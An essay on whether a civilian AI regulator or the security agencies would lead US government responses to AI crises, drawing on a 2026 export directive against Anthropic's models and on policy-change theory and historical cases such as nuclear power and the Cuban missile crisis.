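# How existing institutions shape government responses to AI crises

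## The claim that a civilian regulator would keep control in a crisis

Policy writers disagree about which part of government would take charge in an AI emergency. Some think a civilian AI regulator set up beforehand would keep control of the main decisions rather than lose them to the military and the intelligence services. Others think the security agencies would take over whatever the country had built. Until 2026 the disagreement was largely hypothetical.

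In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes in software that the company did not release it to the public. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that Amazon's researchers had found a way around those safeguards, and that the officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On the afternoon of 12 June Anthropic received a directive barring every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

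The government had no AI regulator to handle the problem, so it used export law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the likely authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often used that power to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The power is meant to stop shipments, and it had a blunt effect on software with users all over the world.

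### The bodies involved

A civilian regulator is a body outside the military and the intelligence services with legal power to set binding rules, demand information or stop an activity. The American car-safety agency is one example. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how it crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

An evaluation body tests AI models and gives advice, but it cannot compel anyone. The main American one is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center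 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Congress has not written its duties into law, which Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identifies as a weakness. Britain's AI Security Institute is also an evaluation body.

The security agencies are the military and the intelligence services. In the United States, the two that matter most for AI are the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), despite its name, is a civilian agency within the Department of Homeland Security. It can give other civilian agencies binding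 orders about their networks, but its work with private companies is mostly advisory.

An AI crisis is an event or disclosure that makes leaders treat AI as an urgent threat or a matter of strategic importance, and that requires a decision within days or weeks. It doesn't have to involve damage. In June, for example, officials acted on a report of a weakness that Amazon's testers had found.

### The argument for building civilian capacity first

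A few weeks after the June ban, Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warned in *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026) that intelligence agencies or the military "could emerge as an easy fallback to the lack ...".

One example is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and alter. Suppose a developer is about to publish such a model and officials fear that it could help someone build a weapon. Safeguards inside the model give little protection, since users can remove them. If the government has no tests designed for open models, no agreed standard for judging the results and no defences against misuse, officials can propose nothing between allowing publication and banning it. A security agency that wants a ban will find it easy to persuade the president. It may then run any later evaluations in secret, where companies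 and civil society have few ways to challenge them. If tests and standards were already in place, a civilian official would at least have another option to propose.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins make fairly modest recommendations. They would start with voluntary reviews at CAISI, enlarge its staff and have it prepare evaluations for open models, with legislation to follow. They worry that a licensing system modelled on drug approval could stifle the industry. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* likewise proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for the safety of the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's capacity to regulate competently later. These are all arguments for civilian capacity, and the claim that a regulator with the power to compel would keep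 control goes further.

There is a decent case for giving a regulator the power to demand information. Voluntary reviews depend on companies coming forward, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves suggest that the events of June may have discouraged companies from doing so. A developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might hesitate to tell anyone after seeing the government shut down a competitor's product overnight. A regulator that could demand the information would not have to rely on the developer's goodwill.

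Spelled out, the claim needs five premises:

1. In a crisis, leaders use what is already available.
2. A working institution is more available than a proposal for one.
3. Leaders give the job to the body that already has jurisdiction and skill.
4. Leaders do not then bypass that body.
5. The body keeps its civilian purpose, and its legal powers reach the activities that matter.

The June ban fits the idea that leaders use what is available. The Commerce Department had an export statute, so it issued an export directive. But this tendency does not necessarily favour civilian institutions. The NSA is also a working institution, and it is older, larger and far better funded than CAISI. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI was receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If leaders simply use whatever is available, they could as easily choose an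 intelligence agency. The claim therefore depends mostly on whether an existing civilian regulator has the authority and staff to get the assignment, whether leaders respect its authority, and whether it remains recognisably civilian once it has the job.

A regulator might have undisputed legal power over every model a company sells but none over models the company uses only internally. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from such internal use. The law could also exclude military and intelligence uses, which would leave even an independent regulator with no say over some of the most important decisions.

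The argument requires all five premises to hold. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five held would be about 33 per cent. They are surely not independent, since a respected agency with clear powers is both more likely to be put in charge and harder to bypass. But it may still be unlikely that all five hold, even if each is plausible on its own.

### The view that the security agencies will lead anyway

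Leicht has argued both for and against the view that security control is coming regardless. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), he rejected the idea that securitisation was inevitable. He uses the term for the transfer of AI capabilities, or of decisions about them, from civilian and commercial circles to the national security apparatus. Defence contracts for AI were then a tiny part of the Pentagon's budget. Private investors were paying for rapid progress, so the government had no need to, and the technology investors in President Trump's coalition wanted it to keep out. Leicht suspected that many predictions of a takeover came from people who stood to gain from one, such as defence contractors and leading developers hoping to shut out newcomers. He also suspected that constantly predicting a takeover might help bring it about. He accepted that an external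 shock could outweigh these factors.

By August 2026 there had been several shocks, and Leicht wrote in *Locked Down* that securitization "will happen", a position he called optimistic fatalism. In his account, the process starts without any law. Officials let developers know that they expect a say over new releases, and developers go along, partly for fear of something worse. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June, then has the NSA decide which models count as a national security matter and lets the government see them before release. An agency that sees a model first can delay its release by taking longer to test it. The government plans to classify the NSA's designations, so outsiders will be unable to check them, and the intelligence agencies can go on arguing that only they know enough to decide. After each new incident, Leicht expects a harsh restriction, then protests,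 then a milder restriction that stays in force.

Leicht has strong grounds for expecting government control. Advanced AI depends on large data centres and specialised chips, which a state can find and control far more easily than it could control encryption software in the 1990s. Companies can offer only partial assurances, for instance that there will probably be few ways around a model's safeguards, which do not satisfy an alarmed politician. But we can infer much less from this about which part of the state would step in. For that, Leicht relies on weaker evidence, namely the NSA's new role and the effects of classification. He himself notes that a Treasury secretary worried about banks did much to drive the events of June.

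Leicht also doesn't think that building institutions in advance is futile. He urges readers to keep AI policy from moving entirely into the intelligence community, because some political oversight survives as long as civilian agencies are involved. His example is CAISI, which looked close to disappearing before the government brought it back into the work. *Locked Down* therefore differs less from the article he had published with Phillips-Robins a month earlier than the word "fatalism" suggests. But Leicht expects a good civilian body to stay involved in decisions, which is a weaker claim than that a civilian regulator would keep control of them.

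### Why it matters who leads

The most obvious drawback of putting a security agency in charge is secrecy. In his 2025 essay, Leicht described how it weakens outside criticism: the government can tell experts that they do not know what the secret systems can do, and it can take contested choices out of public debate by calling them matters of national security. Secrecy also makes appeal difficult, since a company can hardly rebut evidence it has not seen. Leicht also thought that giving a security agency control would be very hard to reverse, because companies and the Pentagon would come to depend on the resulting contracts and budgets. An agency that combined surveillance powers, military uses of AI and control over everyone else's access to AI would hold a great deal of power, and few people could check it.

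Giving governments control over models like Mythos could also leave the world's software less secure. Companies that maintain software want to find and repair its flaws, but governments sometimes want to leave a flaw unrepaired so that their spies can use it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in his May 2026 essay *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that governments are the only wholly legitimate actors with this incentive.

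Security agencies, however, know things that civilian testers do not. The NSA has long experience of attacking and defending computer networks, and it can see intelligence about what foreign governments are attempting. Agencies that run operations around the clock may also move faster than a regulator that has to consult the public before it acts. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a federal taskforce on AI testing that already brings CAISI together with the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies. A civilian lead would probably still draw heavily on military and intelligence staff.

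A civilian regulator also carries risks. Ball's argument about incentives applies to any government body with sole power to block releases. He expects such a body to hoard models and attract political interference, whichever party is in office. He would give much of the checking to private organisations that the government licenses and oversees. The June ban lends his worry some support. It came through a civilian department after meetings of mostly civilian officials, but the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Civilian leadership makes openness and appeal easier to arrange, but the law still has to require them.

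The name of the agency on the letterhead is therefore a poor guide to who is in control. It is more useful to ask who decided, who carried out the decision, who saw the information, and who could contest it. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Bessent, the White House cyber director Sean Cairncross, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met in June to settle the response. The Commerce Department carried it out. The officials had Amazon's warning, but Anthropic says the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern. Accounts conflict on whether the company had a chance to contest the decision. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they had spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came unexpectedly,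 and that the company then had a 90-minute deadline. Neither account mentions an independent body to which Anthropic could have taken its objections before the ban took effect.

### What past cases can settle

Three American episodes are relevant to the argument's premises because in each a civilian body already had legal authority: a special court over intelligence surveillance at the time of the 9/11 attacks, NIST over cryptographic standards for civilian government systems, and the health agencies over vaccines during the Covid pandemic. Such cases can damage the argument more easily than they can support it, because a single well-documented case of a president bypassing a working court with clear jurisdiction would disprove the claim that leaders never bypass the competent body. A weaker claim about how often or under what conditions leaders do this may still be true.

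A case in which a civilian agency kept control of a programme throughout is harder to interpret than one in which it lost control. The agency may have kept control because it was ready and competent, as the claim holds. But the military may not have wanted the job, or the emergency may have been medical, so that nobody seriously considered giving it to an intelligence agency. One case cannot distinguish between these explanations, and three cases chosen because they are informative cannot show how often civilian agencies keep control. Other governments' responses to the AI shocks of 2026 add some variety, but these countries differ from the United States in more than their regulators. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so the US government can order them to withdraw a model in a way that the British and Australian governments cannot.

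## Policy windows, available ideas and sudden policy change

Governments often ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. Political scientists have studied why for decades, and their work bears on two of the premises: that leaders in a crisis use what is already available, and that a working institution is more available than a proposal for one. Most of this research concerns new laws, but the June ban came a day after Jassy's warning, far too soon for any legislature to act. Some of the findings therefore apply to an AI crisis better than others.

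### Problems, proposals and politics

John Kingdon gave the best-known explanation of sudden policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of how health and transport issues reached the top of the US federal agenda. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) describes the three largely independent "streams" of activity in his account. In the problem stream, officials' attention jumps to one of many possible problems, perhaps because of a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions. This takes much longer than a shift in attention, because other specialists have to criticise a proposal, amend it and get used to it before it seems feasible. Kingdon called this process softening. In the politics stream, officials acquire a motive and an opportunity to act, for instance through an election or a change in the public mood. Major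 change becomes possible when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon called this short period a policy window.

Public attention and a finished proposal are not enough to change policy without sufficient political support. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, few issues in the United States had more attention than guns, and supporters of wider background checks on buyers soon had a bill. It failed in the Senate in April 2013, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

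Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people, inside or outside government, who push a proposal for years and look for a problem to attach it to. He compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave" because they can prepare for an opportunity but can rarely create one. The solution therefore often exists before the problem does. Cairney (2018) concludes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that it is too late to start designing a solution once a problem has attracted attention.

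The solution may also fit the problem badly. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues give the example of George W. Bush and Dick Cheney, who used the political climate after 9/11 to argue for invading Iraq, although Iraq had not carried out the attacks. So the premise that leaders use available ideas may well be true, but it gives little reason to expect that they will pick good ones.

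The economist Milton Friedman had made a similar point in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. Only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, he wrote, and "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should keep alternatives alive until they became politically possible. His remark is popular with people who hope to influence AI policy. One online essay, *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, endorses it at "about 90% strength" and advises advocates to have a binder of proposals ready. A reader replied that the Trump administration had made many radical changes without any crisis. That is a fair objection to Friedman but not to Kingdon, who thought a change of government could open a policy window by itself.

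However, both men were writing about proposals, which don't need an agency behind them. If a crisis makes leaders turn to ideas that are already available, a good think tank memo might serve them as well as a regulator with 500 staff.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters changed policy mainly where an organised community had proposals ready. Seismologists and engineers already had a federal research programme and a list of measures they wanted, and they pressed for those measures when an earthquake drew Congress's attention. There was no comparable group of professionals for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Congress had argued since the 1970s over bills to settle who should pay for oil spills. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 ended the deadlock, and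 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

A regulator could provide much of what the earthquake experts had. Its staff would know the subject, meet regularly with outside specialists and keep a list of the powers the regulator lacks. But a professional society and a few university departments could do some of this too, and Birkland's comparison does not isolate the effect of having a public agency.

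Birkland's findings are also difficult to apply to AI. He studied potential focusing events, which are sudden, rare and harmful, and his definition, quoted by Petridou and colleagues, requires that policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. That is normally true of an earthquake. In June 2026, however, Amazon's chief executive warned officials privately, and they had settled their response before the public knew of the problem. Outside experts with proposals ready had no chance to offer them. Future AI crises may often begin this way, since the first evidence of a dangerous capability will probably come from a company's own tests. Only the people officials choose to consult can then propose ideas, which is an argument for having a civilian body that officials are used to consulting.

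### The powers in the USA PATRIOT Act

The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance and investigative powers after 9/11, is the standard example of existing proposals becoming law after a crisis. President Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks. It ran to more than 300 pages, and officials could hardly have thought up all of it in that time.

The Justice Department had already sought several of the powers that Congress granted in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for looser rules on roving wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone instead of covering a single line. Congress left the request out of the antiterrorism law it passed the next year, but the 2001 act extended roving wiretaps to foreign-intelligence investigations. In 2000 the department had also asked Congress to make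 clear that investigators could collect the addressing information of internet messages under the lenient rules for recording dialled phone numbers, and the act did so. Another section let agents investigating any federal crime search a home and tell the owner later. A similar provision had appeared shortly before in a bill about methamphetamine.

Congress made the decision, but it worked largely from the Justice Department's list. The FBI, which belongs to that department, gained most of the new powers. Outsiders could see little of how it used them, because the act barred companies that received certain orders for records from telling anyone. This secrecy also made the orders hard to contest. Congress did, however, set many of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them. The warrantless surveillance that President Bush authorised in the same month did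 not rest on the act, which shows that a crisis can also lead to executive action outside new legislation.

gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post about preparing AI proposals for a crisis, puts the act beside two other laws. One is the bank rescue of 2008, whose terms grew largely out of a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The other is a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. It drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the public learned of SolarWinds, a hack that reached many government networks. In all three cases, gabsherm notes, the successful proposals came through relationships inside government.

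This supports the premise that working institutions have an advantage over proposals. An agency has lawyers who can draft legislation and staff who remember what Congress refused it last time. A civilian AI regulator would presumably have its own list of requests within a few years. But the agency with the list in 2001 was a law enforcement department that wanted more surveillance, and the NSA and the Pentagon also have lawyers and experienced staff. In an AI crisis, the security agencies' list could easily be longer than the regulator's.

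These examples probably exaggerate how much preparation matters, because writers pick them after the fact from laws that passed. Washington also has many draft bills that no crisis helped to pass. To measure the value of preparation, researchers would have to include crises in which ready proposals failed, as the background-checks bill did, and crises in which leaders improvised successfully.

Leaders can devise a policy in a week, but they usually need an existing office to run it. Existing institutions shaped even US Covid income support, which was unprecedented in scale. Congress wanted to replace the wages of people who had lost their jobs, but many states' unemployment offices ran on computer systems too old to calculate a share of each worker's pay. Congress therefore settled on a flat supplement of $600 a week, which left many people with more than they had earned at work.

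### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied what happens to institutions as well as ideas. They argued that most policies barely change for long periods, while a few undergo large, sudden changes. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney (2011) explains the stable periods through policy monopolies, in which a small group of officials and interest groups controls an issue and a widely accepted idea justifies their control. That idea is the policy image, the way people understand and talk about the issue. If everyone regards an issue as technical, dull or already solved by experts, outsiders have little reason to interfere.

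People who lose out under a policy monopoly can take their case to another venue, such as a court, a different congressional committee or another level of government. They will do better if they can change the policy image, because a new image gives new institutions a reason to get involved. As more institutions do so, press coverage grows and attracts still more participants, and the monopoly may collapse. Something similar could happen with an AI model. The Commerce Department is the natural venue while people see the model as a commercial product, but once they see it as a tool for breaking into banks, the Treasury and the NSA have good reasons to seek a role.

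Kingdon thought that even a good idea needed years of softening before officials would accept it. Cairney and Jones point out that Baumgartner and Jones expected less of this when an issue moves to a new venue, because the people there have no commitment to the old policy. If a civilian regulator has spent five years building a system of tests and negotiated fixes, its staff will resist a proposal to lock up every advanced model in government facilities. An agency new to the subject has no commitment to that system and might adopt the proposal in a week.

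The theory also gives a reason to doubt that any specialist agency would keep full control during a crisis. In ordinary times, governments handle thousands of issues by leaving each to a few specialists. When an issue becomes urgent enough, presidents and other senior politicians take it up themselves, though they can deal with only a few issues at a time. That is roughly what happened in June. An AI regulator might have changed the advice that senior officials got and the measures open to them, but it is hard to believe that it would have kept them from getting involved.

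Baumgartner and Jones later looked for the pattern in government budgets. Suppose two countries each have 100 spending programmes. In both, the average yearly change in spending is zero and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the changes spread, is about 10 percentage points. In the first country, the changes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In the second, 96 programmes rise or fall by 2 per cent and the other four rise or fall by 50 per cent.

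| Size of the year's change, up or down | Programmes in the first country | Programmes in the second country |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 per cent | 38 | 96 |
| 5 to 20 per cent | 57 | 0 |
| Over 20 per cent | 5 | 4 |

Budget changes in the two countries have the same spread, but the second country has hardly any moderate ones. Its distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme changes are far more common than under a bell curve. In the first country, a programme would change by 50 per cent or more about once in 1.7 million years. In the second, four programmes do so every year. Yet if every programme ran the same risk each year, someone who followed just one programme in the second country for ten years would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing a big change, and could infer very little from that about the next ten years.

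Real budgets look more like the second country's, though less extreme. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner examined yearly changes in American federal spending programmes since the Second World War. They found more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and far more very large ones than a normal distribution would produce. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), they and other colleagues reported the same broad pattern in a range of Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. Local budgets were less prone to large jumps than national ones.

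Their explanation is that officials have limited attention and institutions make change difficult, so governments do too little while a problem builds up and then a great deal at once. That is plausible, but a heavy-tailed distribution does not prove it. If most programmes are naturally quiet and a few are naturally volatile, combining them in one chart will also produce a tall peak and heavy tails, even if each programme follows a bell curve. Wars and recessions also cause large changes.

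The budget research is still some of the best evidence in this field, because anyone can check the figures. It gives good reason to expect AI policy to change in jumps, but we cannot use it to predict when a jump will come or which agency will gain from it.

### How nuclear power lost its protectors

Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* quotes a passage in which Baumgartner and Jones include the policy monopoly that ran American nuclear power among those "destroyed or radically altered". This case is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a crisis strengthens the institution already in charge.

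In the early 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency set up after the Second World War, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw the commission and wrote the laws it worked under. Utilities and reactor makers were content, and the public mostly associated nuclear power with cheap electricity and technical progress. By the usual tests of readiness, the commission was very well prepared, with money, legal powers, thousands of experts and strong support in Congress.

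That support began to break down in the late 1960s. Scientists, including some in the commission's own laboratories, questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Environmental groups and local residents objected to particular plants, and press coverage became more critical. The opponents had little hope of persuading the Joint Committee, so they looked for other venues. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had not properly considered environmental harm when licensing reactors. Other congressional committees held hearings, and state governments began to intervene.

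In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and nuclear weapons to a separate energy agency. In 1977 it dissolved the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Utilities ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the end of the century, and they eventually cancelled more than a hundred of those they had already ordered.

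Several years of rising attention brought down the commission, rather than one dramatic failure. The accident at Three Mile Island, which many people remember as the event that stopped American nuclear power, came later, in March 1979. Attention was not the only cause. Reactors cost much more than utilities had expected, and demand for electricity grew more slowly. The Nixon administration, alarmed by the oil embargo of 1973, had its own reasons for wanting a separate agency for energy research. Even so, the episode counts against the idea that an established institution with undisputed expertise will naturally benefit when its subject becomes urgent. The commission had acquired a record that its opponents could attack.

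A sudden shock can have the same effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed American financial regulation after the crash of 2008, abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. That office had supervised Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, and the insurer AIG's parent company. The act also enlarged the Federal Reserve's role and created a consumer finance regulator that Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed in a 2007 magazine article.

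Whether a crisis helps or harms a regulator probably depends a good deal on who looks responsible. Birkland observed that people use disasters to argue that a policy has failed and that the harm would not have happened "if only" someone had acted. Suppose an AI regulator approves a model and criminals then use it to shut down a hospital network. The regulator's critics will have an obvious case for giving its job to somebody else. If the crisis is that a foreign company has built a far more capable model, nobody can easily blame the regulator, and leaders may turn to it for help. The premise that a working institution is more available than a proposal is much more likely to hold in the second case.

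In both American examples, though, regulation stayed under civilian control. Many of the Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff moved to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and other bank regulators took over the thrift office's duties. These episodes should worry someone who cares about civilian control in general less than someone who cares about one particular agency.

### How much weight the theories can bear

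Critics of Kingdon's theory usually complain that nobody can prove it wrong. An analyst can explain a law passed after a disaster by saying that a window opened and the three streams met, or explain the lack of a law by saying that one of the streams was missing. Both outcomes fit the theory unless someone has said beforehand how to recognise a ready proposal or a favourable political mood. The concept of a focusing event has the same weakness, and Petridou and colleagues accept that nobody can know in advance whether an event will become one.

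Cairney argues that the flexible metaphor of streams and windows is the theory's weakness, though admirers consider it a strength. In a 2016 review, *A River Runs Through It*, Michael Jones and colleagues found 1,933 articles published since 2000 that cited Kingdon's approach, but only 311 applied it. They also found that analysts used the same words without sharing definitions. Cairney and Jones then looked closely at 41 studies, mainly from a list that a leading supporter of the theory had chosen to show the field at its best. Few connected their case to wider theories of policymaking in any depth, and some showed an incomplete grasp of Kingdon's own concepts.

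Supporters have tried to fix this. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe an international effort to agree on hypotheses, test them systematically and try the theory outside the United States. They count another 334 applications between 2014 and 2022. In *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, Cairney (2024) expects the call for rigour to appeal to a small core of researchers, not to the many who use Kingdon's book by itself. Birkland acknowledges shortcomings in the research on focusing events and proposes a new set of variables in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process*.

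For AI, the topics researchers have studied may matter as much as the quality of their methods. Of the 334 studies that DeLeo and colleagues counted, 27 per cent were about health, 25 per cent about governance and 13 per cent about the environment. Defence was not among the leading topics. Researchers know much less about how well the theory works when a few officials decide in secret, on classified evidence, without needing a vote.

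The theories are still of some use. Many different cases support the modest claim that governments in a hurry favour measures somebody has already worked out, and it would be surprising if it were false. There is much less evidence for the stronger claims about when a window will open or who will benefit.

### What can be ready before a crisis

"Available" can mean several things, and advocates of a civilian regulator tend to conflate them. A government might have an idea, such as licensing the most capable models, or a draft law that sets out the idea in detail. It might also have a staffed body that can start testing models immediately, or a legal power, such as the authority to order a company to stop selling something. In June 2026, CAISI had staff but almost no legal power. The Commerce Department's export statute provided a legal power that officials could use without understanding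 AI.

Ideas are easy to produce and last a long time, but they are no use in the first days of an emergency. Kingdon and Friedman would expect them to matter in the following months, when legislators want to show they have acted. The people who promote an idea also don't control who carries it out. If civilian reformers persuade everyone that the government should test models before release, officials can still give the testing to the NSA, as Executive Order 14409 partly does.

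Having a draft law ready saves legislators weeks of work on definitions and procedures. It should also give the drafters time to find out whether the scheme would work. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) warns that windows can close before viable solutions have enough evidence behind them. Having too many drafts may also be a problem. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, which summarises Kingdon, says a window can close because no single alternative emerges.

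In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for preparing AI measures before a crisis. They consider international agreement close to impossible until a disaster makes the harm from inaction too great. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, in modules that diplomats can fit to whatever happens. Their model is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer that phases down a family of refrigerant gases. A full American-led draft existed years before governments agreed to the amendment.

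They consider staffed bodies even more important. They argue that crises speed up the use of existing mandates, forums and emergency procedures but "rarely create them from scratch". They compare three emergencies. In the financial crisis of 2008, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and authority to act. During Covid, the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate governments, and international cooperation largely failed. In 2017, the malicious software WannaCry locked up computers around the world and disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was less than a year old, but its technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response.

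That case supports the premise that leaders use a working institution, but not the hope that the institution will be civilian. The hospitals had a civilian ministry, but the most relevant experts worked at the centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency.

Three cases are also too few to show which condition was responsible for the outcome. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the 2008 response to a combination of four conditions: harm to all the major powers, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the problem and concentrated authority. Covid differed in nearly all of these respects. Governments might have cooperated badly in 2020 even with a much stronger World Health Organization, because they were competing for the same vaccines.

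The paper's advice on AI safety institutes is close to the argument for a civilian regulator. It recommends giving the institutes formal duties in a crisis, instead of a merely advisory role, and giving governments emergency powers that take effect under conditions fixed in advance, subject to the courts. The paper appeared in March 2026. When the Mythos and Fable models alarmed officials a few months later, CAISI had no such duties, and the government used a trade law. This fits the paper's view that governments fall back on existing mechanisms, but it doesn't test the further claim that a mandate for CAISI would have produced a better outcome.

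Legal powers are the quickest of the four to use, since an official may only have to sign a letter. Kingdon, Birkland, and Baumgartner and Jones offer the least guidance on them, because they mainly studied how policy changes, not how officials choose among the powers they already have. Officials tend to find unexpected uses for broad powers. Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue on the understanding that the Treasury would buy bad mortgage assets, but within weeks the Treasury was using the money to buy bank shares. Officials used the Export Control Reform Act in a similar way in June. A government with a broad power and no staffed body to advise on it can act very quickly but make rather poor decisions.

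All this would favour a civilian AI agency if it were the only institution leaders could choose. In practice, several agencies will have staff, and several will have some relevant power. Kingdon's theory helps explain why an opportunity for action arises, and Baumgartner and Jones's theory helps explain why authority can move to a new venue, but neither provides a rule for predicting which institution leaders will choose.

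A draft law can settle which agency is responsible by naming one, as the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks did. It required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Senior Justice Department officials complained publicly that the bill left out the FBI, but Congress passed it anyway, with a requirement that CISA share the reports with other agencies. Companies' duty to report would begin only after CISA had written the detailed rules, and the law allowed three and a half years for that.

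## Bureaucratic politics and which agency gets the job

When a law names the responsible agency, as the 2022 law on cyberattack reports did, officials have less to argue about. But most emergencies involve the work of several agencies, and someone has to choose among them. The case for a civilian regulator assumes that leaders will choose the agency with jurisdiction and skill. The best-known research on that assumption concerns a nuclear crisis.

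### Three explanations of one decision

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy secretly discussed the response with a group of advisers, the ExComm, for a week and then announced a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), explains the choice of a blockade three times, using a different model of government each time.

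The rational-actor model treats the state as one person who has goals, compares options and picks the best. The ExComm considered six options: doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Cuba's leader Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike on the missiles alone, and a blockade. Doing nothing would have made American warnings worthless. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers and invited retaliation, perhaps against Berlin. A blockade showed resolve, left the next move to Khrushchev and kept any fighting in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger.

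Allison's organisational model treats a government as a set of large, loosely connected organisations, each with its own routines. Leaders mostly choose among things these organisations already know how to do. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy wanted a small, "surgical" air strike. The Air Force adapted an existing plan for a large attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties against airfields and storage depots as well as missiles. Its manuals classed the missiles as mobile, so its planners assumed that the Soviets might move some before the bombs fell. A closer look showed that moving them would take about six days, but this came in the second week, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

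In the bureaucratic-politics model, policy comes out of bargaining among officials with different jobs, interests and amounts of influence. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike. The advisers he trusted most favoured a blockade: his brother Robert, his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The military chiefs and the director of the CIA were among those who supported an air strike, but their backing reassured him less. Allison thought that a different group of advisers might well have produced an attack.

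He also popularised the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that officials' posts shape the policies they support. An admiral, for example, will tend to favour a naval response.

### What the models predict for AI

Suppose a developer tells the White House that its newest model can break into the systems that control power grids. On the rational-actor view, the president should give the lead to the agency best suited to the government's goal. That favours a civilian regulator if the goal is to test the model and repair its safeguards, but an intelligence agency may look like the better choice if the president mainly wants to keep the model away from China. So even perfectly rational leaders would choose a regulator only if they define the problem as one that regulators exist to solve.

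The organisational model predicts that the agency with a usable routine will lead. A regulator with broad legal powers might still be passed over because its staff have never drafted an emergency order overnight. They would need a rehearsed procedure, secure communications, and someone on call at weekends.

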